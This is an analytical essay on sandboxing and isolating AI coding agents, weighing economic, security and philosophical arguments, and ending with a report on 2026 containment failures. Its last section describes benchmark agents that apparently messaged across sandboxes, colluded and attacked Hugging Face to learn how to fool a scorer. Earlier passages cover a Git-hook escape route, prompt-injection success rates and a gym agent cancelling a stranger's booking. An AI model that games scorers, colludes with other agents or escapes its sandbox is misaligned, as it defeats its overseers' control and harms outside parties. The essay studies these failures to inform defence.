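The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, *D* is $400,000, every attack succeeds at first, and *S(z, v)* equals *v*/(0.00001*z* + 1). Spending $100,000 halves the probability that an attack succeeds and saves $200,000. Another $100,000 would reduce the probability only from a half to a third, saving about $67,000, so the firm should stop at $100,000, a quarter of the loss it expected at the start. For two broad families of the function *S*, they proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/*e* of that expected loss, or about 37%.

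*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to agents. It advises spending no more than a third of the expected harm on human review, circuit breakers and records of what agents did, and calls a program that spends more "over-insuring".

The mathematics doesn't support such a general rule. Gordon and Loeb proved their bound only for particular functions, and assumed that a firm could increase its spending smoothly, with no fixed costs. Willemson constructed counterexamples in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. Under the original conditions, the best amount to spend can come close to 50% of the expected loss, and with one technical condition relaxed, it can approach 100%. He started from threats that a firm can remove completely by spending enough. Isolation may well remove some threats completely, since cutting off the network closes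 that route for a leak.

The one-third rule can lead a manager to reject isolation that would save money. If the invented company faces one breach per million tasks, its expected loss is $182,500 a year. Isolation costs $91,250 and prevents $164,250 of that loss, leaving the company $73,000 better off. But a manager who followed the rule would turn it down because it costs half the expected loss.

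Gordon and Loeb's more useful lesson is to spend money where each dollar prevents the most loss, which may not be where the danger is greatest. They point out that if many people already know a firm is selling one of its businesses, keeping the news confidential may cost more than it is worth. Similarly, hiding a file from an agent achieves little if a dozen other programs on the laptop can leak it.

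Their model also excludes catastrophes, because it assumes a risk-neutral firm, one that is indifferent between losing $5,000 for certain and a 1% chance of losing $500,000. Gordon and Loeb concede that this assumption becomes unrealistic for very large losses, and they don't intend the model for national or public assets. A company that a $500,000 loss would bankrupt has reason to isolate its agent well below the threshold. Someone who treats isolation as an overhead can allow for this by counting ruin as worse than its dollar value, but then has to decide how much worse.

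### When outsiders bear the loss

So far the company has counted the whole $500,000 as its own loss. If half of it falls on outsiders, such as customers whose records leak, and the company counts only its own $250,000, the threshold doubles to about 11 in ten million. Economists call the outsiders' half an externality, because the company makes the decision but doesn't bear that loss.

If the true risk is 8 in ten million, isolation costs the company $91,250 a year and prevents $131,400 of expected loss, half of which would fall on outsiders. The company therefore saves $25,550 a year by leaving isolation off, while outsiders' expected losses rise by $65,700. In Choi's model, too, counting outsiders' losses widens the range of conditions in which better AI should lead to less deployment.

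None of this refutes the overhead view, since a regulator could add up everyone's costs and reach 5.6 in ten million again. But the person who chooses the sandbox settings usually doesn't count everyone's costs, so "isolate only when it pays" is a poor rule for deployers to apply for themselves.

The standard reply is liability. If the law makes the company compensate outsiders in full, a breach costs it $500,000 again and its threshold returns to 5.6 in ten million. Insurance can also help. An insurer covering a thousand similar companies would expect around 200 breaches a year at the threshold rate, so it could estimate the breach rate within months, which one company could not do in a decade. It could then charge less to companies that isolate their agents, and its prices would give each of them an estimate of the risk.

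Liability works only if victims find out about the leak, trace it to the agent and prove it. Anthropic's account of its own logs showed that a leak can look like an ordinary authorized request even to the company that runs the agent. If outsiders recover only a quarter of their losses on average, the company's threshold is still about 8.9 in ten million. Compensation may also fall short of the harm, for example when the leak exposes someone's medical history.

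The company must also be able to pay the claims against it. A startup with only $100,000 can't lose more than that, however large the claims. Its threshold is about 28 in ten million, five times the threshold when everyone's losses are counted. A legal duty to insure would narrow this gap.

Insurance then brings back a version of the original problem, because a company saves nothing by isolating its agents if the policy covers the whole loss and the premium is the same with the sandbox on or off. Herley describes a similar problem in banking. American rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days, and many banks promised to cover the whole loss, so customers had little reason to take precautions. An insurer can require the sandbox as a condition of the policy, but then it has to check settings that a developer can change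 in seconds. The company also has to enforce the condition on its own staff, because a developer who finds the sandbox annoying doesn't pay the premium.

Pooling also works best when breaches happen independently. A thousand companies may well use the same model and install the same packages, and one poisoned package could reach all of them in the same week. If each lost $500,000, the claims would come to $500 million, about five times what the insurer expected to pay in a year.

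## Does isolation make agents more useful?

Companies that make coding agents often claim that a sandbox lets their agents work faster and with fewer interruptions. Treating all isolation as a cost assumes the opposite, that restricting an agent always prevents some of its work or slows it down. If the companies are right, some isolation is not a cost, even before counting the harm it prevents.

### Fewer questions

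When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. An agent upgrading a library would ask before installing the new version, again before running the tests, and again before each fix, and work stopped each time until the user answered.

A sandboxed agent has to ask for approval only when it needs to go outside the sandbox's boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that commands that stay within the permitted folders and hosts run without approval, since the operating system already keeps them away from everything else. In the company's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that in Cursor, another coding agent, sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.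 We can't use the two percentages to judge which sandbox is better, because one company counted prompts and the other counted stops, and their agents may not have asked about the same things to begin with. Zed, which makes a code editor, also cites tedious approvals as a reason for sandboxing its agent's terminal by default.

An agent that prompts less often still can't work alone. Suppose it would ask for approval 50 times, at even intervals, over an eight-hour night. An 84% reduction leaves eight requests. The developer is asleep, so the agent stops at the first one, after about an hour instead of ten minutes. To work all night, it needs a boundary that blocks forbidden actions without asking for approval, so that it can try another approach. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for running Claude Code unattended, and Docker's sandbox runs Cursor without approval prompts by default.

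### Approval fatigue

Interrupting users with permission prompts might be worthwhile if they used the prompts to catch dangerous actions. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

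An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue.

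The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have worried less about damage than developers would about their own files. Those who got through fifty prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

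A developer who gives up most of her permission prompts therefore probably loses little protection. She might even gain some, if she pays more attention to the few that remain. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they read some of what the agent shows them. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design, though, rather than because it is dangerous. To test the idea, someone would have to measure how many dangerous requests sandbox users catch.

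The 84% and 40% figures can't settle that. They also don't show whether the agents finished more tasks or did less harm, because a company could eliminate prompts by never having its agents ask for permission.

### Administrator rights in a disposable machine

Even an agent that can work without permission prompts may need administrator rights for some tasks. The new library may depend on a system package, and installing one usually requires those rights (on Linux, the "root" account, which can change anything on the machine). Few developers would want to give an agent that access on their own laptop.

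Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes an agent that always has full access inside one of the company's microVMs. The post's author first thought this had to be a mistake. But the agent needs that access to install packages and build containers, and the virtual machine contains any damage. If the agent ruins the system, the developer deletes the virtual machine and starts another. The web version of Claude Code similarly gives the agent full access to its own server.

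In this case the stronger boundary, a separate kernel, lets the agent do more. An agent in a restricted process uses the laptop's own operating system, so the developer has to stop it from altering that system, but an agent with its own kernel can alter nearly everything it finds.

Isolation works only if the important controls are outside the virtual machine, because an agent with root access can switch off controls inside it. According to Anthropic, two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork's virtual machine would still work if an agent gained root access. The company deliberately keeps the other four minimal.

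The project folder is another weak point, since the agent and the developer share it. A malicious agent could add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when the developer next saves a version of the project. The script would run on the laptop, outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. Hooks don't appear in Git's usual list of changes, so she might never notice it. Cursor's sandbox for the Mac blocks writing to the folder that holds the hooks. In its post, Docker recommends checking that folder after each session and reviewing the rest of the agent's work as if a stranger had contributed it. The developer no longer has to approve each command, but she still has to check the agent's work before she runs it.

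### Clean copies

Isolation can also help when nobody is attacking and no prompt is in the way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the files, and credits this arrangement with three benefits:

- Reproducibility. If a test fails, the developer can start again from the same snapshot and see whether it fails again. On a laptop, the failure might depend on a package left over from last week's task.
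- Rollback. The developer can discard a bad attempt along with everything it installed.
- Parallel work. One agent can try the new version of the library while another fixes a bug in code that uses the old one.

The review doesn't measure any of these benefits, but they follow from how snapshots work. It is less clear how much isolation they justify. For reproducibility and parallel work, the separation only has to prevent accidental interference. A container would be enough, even if the agent could read the developer's SSH keys and send them to an outsider over an open network connection.

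A developer can roll back more of an agent's work when tighter limits leave the agent fewer outside systems to change. Restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend an email or remove code that the agent has already published.

The review also claims that a sandbox is a "cognitive boundary" that leaves the model with less to reason about by removing irrelevant files and dangerous options. Cursor's experience suggests that this benefit isn't automatic. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents kept retrying the same blocked command without asking for the permission it needed. Cursor then changed the error messages to name the restriction behind each failure and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. The agents recovered much better, and their scores on the company's internal benchmark improved.

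Whether isolation helps may depend on whether the agent runs into the limits. An agent doesn't have to consider a folder it can't detect, but it does have to deal with a familiar command that fails for no visible reason. A virtual machine with everything the task needs may well simplify the agent's work, while a list of prohibitions on an ordinary laptop may complicate it.

### Boundaries that let programs cooperate

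An older argument that good boundaries make software more useful comes from research on object capabilities. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) uses a game of Solitaire as an example. The game can delete any file its user can if it runs as an ordinary application, but it can't even save the score if it runs as a heavily restricted web applet. A conventional sandbox can allow something in between, but someone has to list the permissions before the program starts, which raises the prediction problem that Werner described. Adding permissions one at a time brings a "torrent of annoying security dialog boxes", a problem much like the one Claude Code's users had twenty years later.

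Their alternative is to hand over access in the same act as the request. They compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program two names. To open whatever files the user might name, `cp` needs access to all of them.
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the command shell open the two files and pass the open connections to `cat`. The program needs no other access to the user's files.

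Both commands do the same job, but the second program could do it with far less access. (In practice, Unix gives both programs all of the user's access.) An object capability works like the open connection. It is a reference that identifies one thing and carries the right to use it. A program can affect only the things it holds references to.

Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) extends this to programs that don't trust each other. Suppose a program, Alice, wants another program, Bob, to do some work that involves a third, Carol. If Alice gives Bob a reference to Carol, he can ask Carol to do anything she offers. Alice can instead give him a reference to an intermediary that forwards only the kinds of message the work requires. She can then let Bob work with Carol even if he might be malicious, because he can do little harm. Without such a limit, Alice would have to trust Bob completely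 or keep him away from Carol. Miller warns that perimeters which only separate programs also prevent them from cooperating. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro want to judge access control partly by how well it gives programs the access they need to cooperate.

Like `cp`, an egress list that permits github.com opens up far more than the task requires. Some agent products already grant narrower access. In Claude Code's web version, the proxy that adds the real Git credential first checks that the agent is pushing only to the branch the task is meant to change, so the agent can publish its work without being able to overwrite everyone else's. Anthropic also notes that a company can deploy an agent much more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can write to the live one.

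The argument is harder to apply when the request is vague. Someone who types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has named the two files, but someone who asks an agent to get the tests passing again hasn't named any, and the agent discovers what it needs as it works. A person or another program then has to decide whether each new request for access fits the task. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro built a demonstration desktop and a prototype for existing applications, where people could grant access by choosing a file. Agents make many of those choices for people, which is part of their appeal.

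### Useful compared with what?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent finishes 40 tasks a day with no sandbox and no approvals, 20 if a person has to approve every risky action, and 36 in a sandbox with no approvals. Isolation then adds 16 tasks a day compared with requiring approvals but removes 4 compared with having no restrictions, so the sign of *L(s)* depends on which case isolation is compared with.

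Many people already let agents act without approving each step. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A sandbox can't save these users many prompts, because they have already turned them off. It would reduce the damage their agents could do, but they would experience it mainly as a restriction.

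Companies can also remove permission prompts without isolating the agent. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks each risky action against what the user asked for. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made this the default on several of its plans in August 2026, and says that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes for review. The comparison wasn't controlled, and developers who adopt a new mode early may already have been more productive.

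If automated approval let the invented agent finish 38 tasks a day, the 36 it finishes with a sandbox would no longer look like a gain, even though 36 is far better than 20. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. But the automated check lets some harmful actions through, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended running it in an isolated environment. When a company uses both, much of the reduction in prompts comes from the check, and the sandbox limits the damage when the check fails.

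Most of the usefulness that isolation adds therefore depends on agents being able to do harm. That risk is why people require agents to ask for approval and deny them administrator rights. If an agent were certain never to do harm, its user could stop requiring approval and give it full control of the laptop, and a sandbox would add nothing in either respect. Clean copies would still be useful, as they are for software that people trust.

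These benefits are all instrumental, so they don't support the end-in-itself view, but they do contradict a common version of the overhead view, in which tighter limits always make an agent less useful. For example, a developer who would never give an agent root access on her laptop can give it root access in a virtual machine and have it upgrade the library overnight.

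## Why treat isolation as a goal?

A company that enforces a ceiling on blast radius will sometimes lose a day's work to it when, as far as anyone can tell, the ceiling prevented no harm. People who hold the requirement view accept this. Their case rests mostly on how badly people estimate rare harms and on what people can check, so they can make it without believing that agents are unusually dangerous.

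### Causes nobody listed

Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily made agent failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do grows with every new capability and grant of access. It concludes that the engineering question is how to cap that damage. Such a cap applies regardless of what causes the failure.

An estimate of *H(s)* can include only the mishaps people have thought of. A defender of the overhead view can reply that *H(s)* itself covers every possible mishap, so it already counts a limit's benefit against each cause. But Anthropic lists the phishing exercise, in which an employee ran an attacker's prompt, among the risks it had missed, so an estimate made the month before the exercise would probably have left it out. A block on the credentials file would still have worked, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting why the agent tries to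 read the file.

A boundary protects against harm even when nobody foresaw the cause, but someone still has to decide which files and hosts to close off, and they may overlook a route the agent could use. Blocking everything by default helps, because whatever the designer forgets stays closed.

### Small exceptions

Suppose a developer lifts a restriction that takes ten minutes of her day. She runs 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, and each task now has an extra 1-in-50,000 chance of a leak that would cost $500,000. (These numbers are invented.) She saves about 42 hours a year, worth about $4,200 at $100 an hour, but adds $50,000 in expected losses, about twelve times as much.

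But she has a 90% chance of getting through the year without a leak, so nine out of ten developers who make this mistake will see a daily gain and no loss. If their manager asks how the looser setting worked out, they will honestly say it worked well.

Exceptions that are reasonable separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose one developer lets an agent read customer records to trace a bug, and another later opens its network connection so that it can look up documentation. Either exception alone would be reasonable, because the agent can leak sensitive data only if it has both the data and a way to send it. If the agent also reads untrusted content, it now has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta", although nobody decided to give it that combination. With a ceiling on the blast radius, the second developer would have had to consider the agent's access to customer records before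 opening the connection.

Both mistakes violate the overhead view's own rule, which is to compare whole settings by their true expected harm. So the argument counts against using the overhead view as a working method, but doesn't show that its standard is wrong. Managers can also be biased toward too much isolation. After a well-publicized breach, they may well ban useful access that was never dangerous.

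A ceiling doesn't help much either if the developer who wants an exception can raise it. When Anthropic began to grant access it had once refused, it may have learned that the access was safe enough or got used to the risk.

### What a test can show

A developer can test a network limit in under a minute by trying to reach an unlisted address from inside the sandbox. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, recommends automating such checks before any agent run (CoSAI, 2026). A program would confirm that the agent has no route to the network and that the file boundaries hold, just as small tests check the rest of a programmer's code.

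Nobody can check a probability that quickly. In the earlier expected-cost example, a company needed nearly 15 years without a breach to be confident that its risk was low enough. The probability also depends on how hard an attacker tries. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt but around 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. Repeated attempts don't open a closed connection unless the attacker finds a flaw in the sandbox itself.

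But passing the test shows only that the agent couldn't reach one address by one route. Claude Cowork's proxy would have passed before the upload attack, since it correctly blocked unlisted hosts and allowed Anthropic's own servers. A tester can verify that the sandbox enforces a list, but someone still has to judge whether the list keeps the possible damage below the ceiling.

### When a limit and a price agree

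If people knew all the probabilities, they could use either rule and get the same answer. Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability *p* under every setting and always does the most damage it can, so that *H(s)* = *p* × *B(s)*. Let *s\** be the setting with the smallest *L(s) + H(s)*, and set the ceiling at *B(s\*)*. Every setting under that ceiling has no more expected harm than *s\**. None of them can also lose less usefulness than *s\**, because its total would then be below the smallest total. So someone who follows the ceiling rule also picks *s\**.

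Here is an invented example with three network settings and yearly figures:

| Network | Usefulness lost | Blast radius | Total cost if *p* is 1 in 1,000 | Total cost if *p* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | $9,000 | $100,000 | $9,100 | $9,010 |
| Short list of hosts | $3,000 | $1 million | $4,000 | $3,100 |
| Open | $0 | $10 million | $10,000 | $1,000 |

At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the short list is cheapest, and a ceiling of $1 million leads to the same choice. If a new model lowers the risk to 1 in 10,000, the open network becomes cheapest, and a company that keeps its old ceiling wastes $2,100 a year. But if the company opens the network and the risk hasn't fallen, it loses $6,000 a year. Opening the network therefore makes sense only if the company is at least 74% sure that the new model lowers the risk as much as claimed.

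A defender of the overhead view can do that calculation too. Doubt about the probability is a reason for caution, but not yet for preferring a fixed limit to a calculation.

### Limits under uncertainty

In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) asked when a central authority should order a certain quantity and when it should set a price and let producers respond. For instance, a government can limit pollution with an emission standard or tax each unit. The two methods give the same result if the authority has complete knowledge, but differ if it has to choose before it knows the producers' costs.

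Weitzman was writing about economic planning, so applying his result to agents is an extrapolation. The authority could be a company's security team, the producer could be a product team that runs an agent, and the good produced could be isolation. The security team can order a certain amount of isolation, or it can charge the product team's budget for the access its agent keeps. The product team knows better than anyone what work it would lose through isolation.

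Let *q* be the amount of isolation, *A(q)* the harm it avoids and *C(q)* the usefulness it costs. Each further restriction usually avoids less harm than the one before, so the second derivative *A″* is negative. Each usually costs more, so *C″* is positive. If *σ²* is the variance of the security team's error about the cost of one more unit, the advantage of a charge over an order is approximately

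*σ²*(*A″* + *C″*) / (2*C″²*)

An order is better when this is negative, which happens when the benefits curve more sharply than the costs.

Suppose an agent could read 20,000 customer records, and the security team's best estimate is that 10,000 of them should be hidden. The security team can order the product team to hide that many, or charge it $30 a year for each record left readable. Once 10,000 are hidden, hiding one more costs the product team either $24 or $36 in lost work, with equal probability, and the cost rises by $3 with each additional thousand hidden. Under the charge, the product team hides 12,000 records if the lower figure is correct and 8,000 if the higher one is.

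Once 10,000 records are hidden, hiding one more avoids $30 of harm. If that figure falls by only $1 with each further thousand, the records are all about equally sensitive. The charge then does better than the order by $4,000 a year, because the product team's flexibility saves more in work than it adds in harm. If the figure falls by $9 with each further thousand, dangerous records are sharply divided from ordinary ones. Hiding 2,000 too few then does a lot of harm, and the order does better by $12,000 a year.

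The security team's uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula, because it makes both methods worse by the same amount. So Weitzman's result doesn't support the common argument that a limit is safer simply because nobody knows how likely a breach is.

He does note, as an exception, that an order gains an advantage if isolation tends to be most expensive where it avoids the most harm. That seems likely for agents, because the tasks that a restriction hampers most are often the ones that use the most valuable data, such as answering private mail. Under a charge, the product team would loosen the limits on exactly those tasks.

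A limit also seems to suit leaks better than a charge does. If an agent holds private data and reads untrusted text, the first open route to the outside creates most of the danger, and a second route adds little. A charge per route can't fit this pattern, because a charge high enough to discourage the first route is far too high for the second. Weitzman's model assumes smoothly curving costs and benefits, and he warns that without such assumptions there may be no price that produces the desired amount. A charge works well for wasted computing time, because each wasted dollar does about as much harm as the last.

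A company could therefore use a limit for one kind of access and a charge for another. Weitzman gives the example of combining a quota on fish from a large lake with a price for fish from a small pond.

He thinks planners who don't know the curvatures will often prefer quantities, because they are better for avoiding "very bad planning mistakes". He also says that a pass-or-fail check may be much cheaper than continuous measurement, and that interest groups may more easily bend a price that officials can easily adjust. Both of these practical remarks match the earlier arguments for a ceiling.

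But the case for charges gets stronger as the number of producers with unrelated costs grows. A company with fifty very different agents would lose more by giving them all the same ceiling than a company with two would. It could avoid this by fixing the total and letting teams trade. For example, it might allow ten agents to hold credentials for its live database and have teams bid for the places.

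### From least privilege to least agency

Computer security has had its own rule for limiting access since the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege among their design principles and applied it to users as well as programs.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" also calls for protection that is easy to use, so that people routinely apply it correctly. By that standard, a sandbox that people abandon because it takes too much effort is badly designed, however strong its boundary. The paper's glossary defines "complete isolation" as dividing users into compartments with no flow of information or control between them. Most useful agents need something closer to what it calls "confinement", which lets a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data.

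The principle of least privilege doesn't specify how far to restrict a program. *The Security Principles of Saltzer and Schroeder*, a commentary, points out that one expert might be satisfied when a program runs without administrator rights, while another might insist on a sandbox.

Least privilege also sets no upper limit on access, so it allows access to everything if a task needs it. The requirement view is stricter, because a company that holds it would turn that task down.

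OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has extended the idea to agents. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain that OWASP's earlier work on "excessive agency" didn't go deep enough for systems that plan and act on their own. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the new principle, "least agency", as granting agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks".

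Autonomy differs from privilege. Two agents may both have permission to delete database records, but one deletes whatever it judges to be old, while the other submits a list and waits for approval. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates why this matters with an agent whose tool accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker tricks the agent into treating valid records as old, so it deletes them and then sends the summary and the affected data outside the company, using only tools it has permission to use.

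Sotiropoulos recommends narrow tools, sandboxes, approval for individual actions and limits on how fast an agent can act. A rate limit isolates an agent without withholding any particular record. If an agent can delete only ten records an hour, someone has time to notice a mistake. Approval is a weaker control, given how few testers refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment.

Least agency comes closer to the requirement view than least privilege does, because it limits the tasks an agent should get to "safe, bounded" ones. But it doesn't support the view that isolation is an end in itself, since the bounds are still there for safety.

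### A sandbox with live credentials

A company can follow a rule to run every agent in a sandbox and still be badly exposed. An agent in a well-built virtual machine may hold a working key to the company's live database, and the virtual machine won't stop it from using that key to delete the database.

CoSAI describes a consumer agent built on Claude that was booking a gym class. The gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent cancelled a stranger's without being asked. CoSAI concludes that no isolation boundary would have prevented the cancellation, because the agent was using access it legitimately had.

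CoSAI's conclusion is right about a boundary around the agent's machine, but isolation also includes limits on what the agent can change elsewhere. The ceiling applies to the whole blast radius, including whatever the agent's credentials permit, and a sandbox is only one way to meet it. For example, a proxy on the user's side could have let the agent cancel the user's own bookings but no one else's.

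CoSAI's remedy is to tie each action to a particular person, resource and condition. When one agent delegates work to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first. If an outside service can't enforce these limits, the request should fail.

This answers the objection, but it weakens the argument about testing. The user of the gym agent could not have known that the gym's system would accept a stranger's cancellation. A realistic blast radius depends on the flaws in every service the agent can contact, and nobody can test for all of those. A company that took the ceiling literally might never connect an agent to an outside service. In practice it has to decide which services to trust, which requires the same kind of rough estimate the ceiling was supposed to avoid.

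### An agent that can do no harm

Evidence about harm can't settle whether isolation is a goal in itself, so testing that view takes a thought experiment. Suppose an agent never does damage, even by mistake, and no attacker can hijack it. Everyone affected knows this, so nobody needs reassurance. The agent also keeps snapshots of its work, so it doesn't need a sandbox to undo a bad attempt. Would anything be lost if its user removed the sandbox?

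On the overhead and requirement views, nothing is lost. Many people would probably still feel some reluctance, but that is weak evidence of a loss, because nobody has ever dealt with such an agent and habits that make sense with real agents are hard to switch off. A defender of the end-in-itself view has to find a loss that remains even if we fully accept the description of the agent.

The most promising reason to treat isolation as a goal is that it protects other people's control over what belongs to them. Suppose an agent looking for a missing file on a shared drive opens a colleague's diary and reads it, but keeps no record of it and tells no one. The colleague never finds out, and her life goes on exactly as before. She could still reasonably say that it was up to her who read it.

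Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, defends this kind of complaint. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, society may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. Ripstein argues that this principle can't account for a familiar class of wrongs. In his example, someone slips into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves no trace. You have suffered no harm, but the intruder has used your home without your permission. Ripstein would replace the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle" based on each person's independence from others.

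The law of trespass follows a similar idea. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 case reprinted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man entered someone else's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge said this was not a trespass. The appeal court held that every unauthorized entry is a trespass and that the damage done may affect only the size of the award.

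Philosophers disagree about why such acts are wrong. Archard (2014) thinks taking a mouth swab without consent is wrong because it is a trespass on the body, but he rejects Ripstein's account of sovereignty as the explanation. If the wrong depends on something special about bodies, it may not extend to a diary on a shared drive. *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* argues that harm and sovereignty each capture part of the truth, but that neither provides a valid principle of criminal law.

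An appeal to harm can also explain what is wrong with the harmless nap. Edwards points out in *Harm Principles* that there are many harm principles and that many objections apply to only some of them. One version can support a prohibition that prevents harm, even if a particular violation causes none. A rule against entering other people's houses prevents plenty of harm, partly because householders can't tell harmless intruders from dangerous ones. A rule that all agents need sandboxes could have the same justification. But everybody was supposed to be able to recognize the harmless agent as harmless, so this explanation gives no reason to isolate it.

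### Other people's boundaries

Suppose Ripstein is right, and reading the diary wrongs the colleague without harming her. The sandbox would then be valuable because it stops the agent from reading the diary. It would still be a means, but to respecting her control over her diary instead of preventing harm. And if we also suppose that the agent never opens anything without permission, it again seems that we would lose nothing by removing the sandbox.

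A defender can answer that the colleague has lost something even if the agent never opens the diary. The agent used to be unable to read it, and now her privacy depends on the agent's good behavior, much as a servant with a kind master still depends on the master's kindness. On this account, the limit is part of her independence from the agent as well as a means to it, so it could have final value.

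This is the best argument for treating isolation as a goal in itself, but it applies only where the agent could otherwise reach something that belongs to someone else. It doesn't justify isolating a harmless agent on its user's own spare laptop. And if the colleague gave the agent permission to read her diary, the reason for the limit would disappear. The argument therefore supports her authority to allow or refuse access, rather than isolation itself.

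Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gives boundaries a more basic role. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), he argues that they are missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory. Bargaining theory starts from what each side would have without an agreement, and boundaries help determine that. If an agent can take a colleague's data without her consent, it has no need to offer her anything, but if it can't, it has to ask.

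In a later post, Critch defines boundaries mathematically, using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can't learn anything more about the inside by observing the outside. A cell membrane is a rough physical example.

In a forum comment, Critch describes a trade-off between maximizing utility on one's own and preserving boundaries together with others, so his work doesn't show that boundaries outweigh everything else. A proposal in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* uses boundaries as a safety criterion, requiring an AI system to avoid violating people's boundaries. This could work even if the system didn't value people as ends in themselves.

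*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* shows what a strict version might give up. It quotes the researcher davidad, who suggests that a system built to preserve boundaries could protect people from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the patient's own boundary. The post also objects that a system following only a rule against interfering with others' boundaries could produce a dystopia. If a patient consents to treatment, the case for allowing it again rests largely on consent, and the boundary matters because it gives the patient something to consent to.

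### If the agent has interests

So far we have considered only people's interests. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) argue in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* that some safety measures, including constraint, would raise serious ethical questions if AI systems had interests that matter morally. We would need a very good reason to keep a person in a locked room and inspect all their letters.

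Nobody knows whether any current agent has such interests. Even if one did, a sandbox might not harm it. A prisoner suffers because he wants to see his family and go outside, but an agent may want nothing beyond its task. In the original version of Claude Cowork, the agent ran inside the virtual machine and, according to Anthropic, was unaware that it was in a sandbox. Not knowing about a limit might spare an agent some frustration, though keeping it ignorant could itself be wrong. Isolation may also protect an agent's interests, for example by keeping out people who want to tamper with it.

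Someone with the overhead view can accommodate the objection by counting any harm to the agent among a sandbox's drawbacks. Someone with the requirement view can keep the ceiling and choose whichever setting within it burdens the agent least. Both can treat isolation like quarantine, which we impose on people who have done nothing wrong, but only while they might infect others.

The view that isolation is an end in itself is harder to defend. If the harmless agent had interests and its sandbox frustrated them, the agent would be like someone kept in quarantine after everyone knew they had recovered. A defender could say that the colleague's independence is worth that burden, but would have to explain why locking the diary in a drawer wouldn't work just as well.

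## What do the containment failures of 2026 show?

In 2026, two AI companies and a government institute found that agents in their tests had broken into outsiders' computers or used outside services without permission. Most of these incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack. The tester gives an agent a simulated network and asks it to capture a "flag", a piece of text that it can normally reach only by breaking in. Testers often switch off some of the model's own safeguards first, because they learn little about its skill if it refuses to attack.

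### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case began on July 8, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, and OpenAI meant to keep them from communicating with each other. Their only permitted route out was a shared service that supplied software packages, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

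Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Some of those agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for agents in other sandboxes. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

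The agents achieved more together than one could have alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think even a single, very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the same milestones.

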